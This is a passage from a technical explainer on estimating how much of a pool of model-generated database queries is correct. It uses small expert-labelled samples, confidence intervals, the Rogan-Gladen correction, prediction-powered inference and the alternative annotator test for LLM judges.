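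Training a model on the pool changes its weights, so the pool's mistakes can persist after the exemplars are removed from the prompt. How useful exemplars are in a prompt also doesn't reliably predict how useful they are for training. When Sarukkai and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on their best attempts, its success rate on Wordcraft rose by 19 points, compared with 14 when it used them as exemplars. On database queries, training added 4 points and exemplars added 7. Those attempts had passed the environment's test, unlike the randomly labelled reviews that worked as well as correctly labelled ones in a prompt. With two possible labels, about half of the random labels would be wrong, and a model trained on enough of these reviews would learn nothing about which reviews are positive.

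## Estimating the pool's accuracy from a small expert sample

Before publishing a pool or training a model on it, the user needs to know how much of it is wrong. Someone from the sales office could check all 1,000 queries, but expert time is expensive, and each question in *No Free Labels* took about an hour. The user can instead have an expert label 50 to 200 queries "correct" or "incorrect" and use those labels to estimate p, the share of the pool that is correct.

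### A random sample and its confidence interval

Suppose the expert checks the labels of 100 random queries and finds 60 correct. The estimate of p is 60%, and its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 50% to 70%. If the user repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true p. If 60% of the labels were correct in a sample of 50, the interval would be 46% to 74%, and in a sample of 200 it would be 53% to 67%.

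This formula is unreliable when the measured accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If the expert found 50 out of 50 queries correct, the standard error would be zero, which would imply that every query in the pool is correct. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 93% to 100% here. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no labels, based on simulations of many methods on small samples.

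The sample has to be random. An expert who picks the queries that are quickest to read will see too few complicated ones, and a larger sample chosen the same way won't fix that.

### Correcting the share that a check accepts

The user also has the check's verdicts on all 1,000 queries. The share it accepts, q, is a biased estimate of p, because it includes wrong queries that passed and leaves out correct ones that failed:

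q = pt + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. In a simulation of a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, confidence intervals around the raw share accepted almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

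In the running example, self-verification accepts 82% of the queries, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.7. The correction gives (0.82 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.60, which is the right answer. But if the user had estimated f as 0.65, the result would be 0.68, and an estimate of 0.75 would give 0.47. Dividing by t − f, here 0.2, multiplies every error in the numerator by five.

A sample of 100 labels can't determine f nearly well enough for this. It contains about 40 incorrect queries, so the estimate of f could easily be off by 14 points. If the sample has m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect queries, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about

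√(p² t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀) / (t − f)

With 60 correct and 40 incorrect queries, this is 19 points, compared with 4.9 for counting the correct ones. Using the check would make the estimate nearly four times less precise.

Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a check must be for the correction to do better than counting. If 60% of a large pool is correct, and the check is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect queries, it must be right about 86% of the time. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

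The method suits easier judgments. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from scientific reviews as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model correctly classified 87% of the similar pairs and misclassified 3% of the others as similar. These two rates differ by 0.84, so dividing by that difference enlarges errors only slightly.

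For exact match, q = 0.20, t = 1/3 and f = 0, so the correction again gives 0.60. Because f is zero, the correction depends only on t. A user who assumed two valid answers per question instead of three would use t = 1/2 and conclude that only 40% of the pool was correct.

If a check accepts all 1,000 queries, t equals f, so the formula divides by zero and no correction is possible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a judge of automated transaction agents reported a rate of 0% for a whole batch. It concludes that nobody can put a limit on the true rate without human labels.

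### Error rates from another domain or model

A user could collect fewer labels by reusing t and f from an earlier pool. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the new pool has a different share of correct answers, as long as t and f stay the same. They often change from pool to pool, because f is an average over the mistakes each pool contains.

Suppose self-verification accepts every query that ignores closed accounts and rejects every other wrong query. In the original pool, 280 of the 400 wrong queries ignore closed accounts, so the check accepts 70% of wrong queries (f = 0.7). Another pool is also 60% correct, but only half of its wrong queries ignore closed accounts. The check hasn't changed, but f is now 0.5 and the check accepts 74% of the pool. With the old rates, the user would calculate (0.74 − 0.70) / 0.20 and conclude that only 20% of the new pool was correct.

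*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much the rates vary for real judges. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions, and a judge decided whether their reasoning led to the correct answer. The table gives the rates for one judge, Mistral Large.

| Subject | t, Gemma 3 | f, Gemma 3 | t, Qwen 2.5 | f, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
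| Mathematics | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Biology | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Law | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Engineering | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

In biology, the judge accepted 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers, and the true accuracy was 76.6%. Correcting with the rates measured on Qwen 2.5 gave an estimate of 24.4%, far worse than no correction. The rates measured on Gemma 3 itself were so close together that the interval ran from 0% to 100%. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025), which tested 11 models on 20 datasets, also found that reliability varied with the property being judged and the expertise of the human judges.

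The rates also have to refer to the same unit as q. For example, the rates that Mamooler and colleagues' results imply for single entities can't be used in a formula for whole exemplars.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use the check is to measure its average error on the expert's sample and subtract that from its result on the pool. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Count a correct label or an acceptance as 1 and an incorrect label or a rejection as 0. Then

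estimate = q + average of (label − verdict) over the expert's sample

Suppose the check accepted 84 of the 100 queries in the sample, and the expert found 60 of the 100 correct. The check overstated the sample's accuracy by 24 points, so the user subtracts 24 points from the 82% it accepted in the whole pool and estimates that 58% of the pool is correct. If the sample is random, this estimate is unbiased even when the check is badly biased.

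But a weak check still adds noise. A refinement known as PPI++ therefore gives it a weight, λ:

estimate = share correct in the sample + λ × (q − share accepted in the sample)

The formula gives the original method when λ = 1 and uses only the labels when λ = 0. Fiedler shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction is the same formula with λ = 1/(t − f), if t and f come from the same sample. The weight λ that minimises the standard error is approximately p(1 − p)(t − f) / (q(1 − q)), which is 0.33 for self-verification. The table shows the results of applying each weight to the sample above.

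| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 60% | 4.9 |
| PPI++ | 0.33 | 59% | 4.7 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | 58% | 5.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | about 5 | 50% | 19 |

By chance, 84% of the queries in the sample were accepted, compared with 82% in the pool. The Rogan-Gladen correction turns this 2-point difference into a 10-point change in the estimate.

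On Gemma 3's biology answers, PPI++ estimated an accuracy of 81%, with an interval from 72% to 89% that contained the true 76.6%. But it needs expert labels for answers from the same model, and Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labelled sample's accuracy differs from the pool's. Most versions also assume that the user chose the sample without looking at earlier labels, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). A user who keeps labelling whichever kind of query the model has most often got wrong would need one of the newer extensions.

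### How many labels a check can save

How much PPI++ gains depends on the correlation between the check's verdicts and the expert's labels. If r² is the square of that correlation, n labels in a pool of N exemplars are worth about

n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

labels without the check. For a check that accepts or rejects, r² equals p(1 − p)(t − f)² / (q(1 − q)). The table shows what 100 labels are worth in the pool of 1,000 queries.

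| Check | t | f | r² | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verification | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 106 |
| Exact match | 1/3 | 0 | 0.17 | 118 |
| A better judge | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 153 |
| A very good judge | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 361 |

Arawjo recommends aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and ignoring the judge if r² is below 0.2. By this rule, neither self-verification nor exact match is worth using to estimate p. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, a recent model, agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot responses. If the people and the model each chose the first response half the time, that corresponds to an r² of 0.13, which is also below 0.2.

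Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on these savings. Suppose the labels and verdicts are yes or no, the labelled sample is random, and the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. Then r² is at most 0.5, and no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides.

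For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 exemplars are correct and the judge makes 100 mistakes, for 90% agreement. Even if it rejects all 100 wrong exemplars, it must also reject 100 correct ones, so half of its rejections are wrong and r² is 0.44. If it instead accepts all 1,000 exemplars, agreement is still 90%, but its verdicts contain no information about which ones are correct.

The limit applies mainly to pools from a strong model. In the running example, self-verification agrees with the truth on 66% of the queries, more than the 60% that the model answers correctly. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, but the check still saves very little. Dorner and colleagues also show that if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Savings can therefore still be large on tasks where checking is much easier than answering.

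In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU and MT-Bench, they reached a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Dorner and colleagues note that in earlier studies of such methods, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50%. Using the probability a judge assigned to an answer instead of a plain verdict helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated.

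### Comparing pools and reporting the result

If a user compares two models by the share of their exemplars that one judge accepts, the worse model can come out ahead, because the judge's bias can differ between the two pools. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead at about 14 points.

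High agreement with experts doesn't rule this out. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 on yes-or-no labels led to false findings of a difference in about 37% of tests, instead of the intended 5%. In an example Arawjo constructed, scores from a judge that favours long texts showed no difference between ordinary feedback and a plainer, shorter version that was really 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale. With 15 human labels for each version, prediction-powered inference estimated the difference at 1.43 points.

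Arawjo and Fiedler both provide checklists for reporting such estimates. Together, they recommend stating the judge's exact version and prompt, how the expert's sample was selected, the number of labels, the judge's error rates with intervals, and the correction. The user should also say what the interval covers, since it may account for the random selection of queries but not for variation between runs of the judge. Labels used to find the judge's mistakes and improve its prompt can't also be used to measure its error rates. For that measurement, Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels and treats 15 as the absolute minimum.

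### Which exemplars to label

The expert should label some exemplars that the check accepted and some that it rejected. Labels for accepted exemplars alone are enough to estimate the check's precision, which may be all that a user who discards the rest needs. But they don't show how many correct exemplars the check rejects, so they can't be used to estimate t or p.

The simplest way to cover both is to stratify, which means sampling separately from each group and weighting the results by the size of the group. Self-verification accepts 820 queries, 66% of them correct, and rejects 180, a third of them correct:

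p = 0.82 × 0.66 + 0.18 × 0.33 = 0.60

If the expert labels 82 accepted and 18 rejected queries, the standard error is 4.7 points, the same as with PPI++ and with less calculation, but the user learns little about the rejected queries from 18 labels. With 50 labels from each group, the user learns more about what the check wrongly rejects, but the standard error for the whole pool rises to 5.6 points. An even split would also give a wrong estimate, about 50%, if the user omitted the weights.

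Large groups with a mixture of right and wrong exemplars need the most labels. A user who trusts the references for exact match can treat all 200 accepted queries as correct and have the expert label queries only from the 800 rejected ones. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten correct and ten incorrect items, then using the judge's error rates on those to decide how many more of each to collect. A user can't follow this exactly, because nobody knows which queries are correct until the expert has read them, but the check's verdict gives a rough indication. Stratifying by kind of question, such as those about customers or stock, also makes sense because the check's error rates may differ between kinds.

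The expert should judge each query without seeing the check's verdict, and should record every valid reading of the question. An expert who accepts only one reading will reject valid queries, just as exact match does. The recorded readings can later serve as additional references.

At least some of the queries should go to two experts, working separately. Suppose both label all 100, accept the same 56, reject the same 36 and disagree on 8. Between 56% and 64% of the sample is then correct, depending on who is right about those 8. The confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty. The experts should then discuss the disputed queries, because some disagreements may reveal conventions that the company has never settled.

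### Whether a judge can replace a person

If several people normally label the exemplars, the user may want a model to replace one of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test that compares the model with each person. It doesn't require perfect agreement, which would be unfair because people disagree with each other too. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items.

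1. Leave out one person, say Ann, and compare both her labels and the model's with those of everyone else.
2. Count the share of items on which the model agrees with the others at least as well as Ann does, and the share on which Ann agrees at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than Ann's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
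4. Repeat this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose that over 100 queries the model does better than Ann on 10, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. The model then does at least as well as Ann on 85% of the queries, and she does at least as well as the model on 90%. With an allowance (ε) of 0.2, the model has to beat 70%, which it does easily. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 80%, and a lead of 5 points is too small to be significant with 100 queries. The decision therefore depends heavily on ε, which is a judgment about cost. The suggested allowance is largest for experts because their time is expensive, but a user who needs correct exemplars may prefer a lower one.

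Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On eight of them, at least one model passed, but none passed on the other two without examples in the prompt. In one task, judging photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but had difficulty with questions about shape. A company with only one expert can use a variant of the test that checks whether the model agrees with the expert more closely than a non-expert does.

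*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later version, doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much this changes the agreement within the group. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough.

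One of these datasets had independent correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test against them. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. But it compares the model only with the people in the group. If three annotators have never heard of closed accounts, a judge that also ignores closed accounts can pass. The test also means little when people hardly agree with each other, so Omar and colleagues recommend it only when agreement, corrected for chance, is at least 0.2. In their simulations, random labels began to pass when agreement was below 0.1.

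Trying more judges makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the original test to grading student answers. For 90 of 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed, but only 42% of all 5,787 combinations did. A user who picks the best of dozens of combinations should test it again on new labels.

### From the pool's accuracy to individual exemplars

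Even a perfect estimate of p doesn't show which queries are wrong. Passing the alternative annotator test can justify replacing a person with a judge, but that judge can still be wrong about any particular query.

However, an expert's sample of 100 contains about 60 queries that the expert has individually checked and found correct. A prompt often needs only a few dozen exemplars, so the user may be able to take them all from the sample and leave out the other 900. The user would then need other questions to test the prompt.

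The wrong queries in the sample also help the user find faults in the rest of the pool. If 300 of the 400 wrong queries ignore closed accounts, about 30 of the 40 in the sample will have that fault, and the expert will notice the pattern quickly. The user can then search the remaining queries on the customer table for those that lack the closed-account flag and have the expert check them. Rare faults are harder to find this way. A fault in 30 of the 1,000 queries has about a 96% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 100, but a fault in 5 has a 41% chance.
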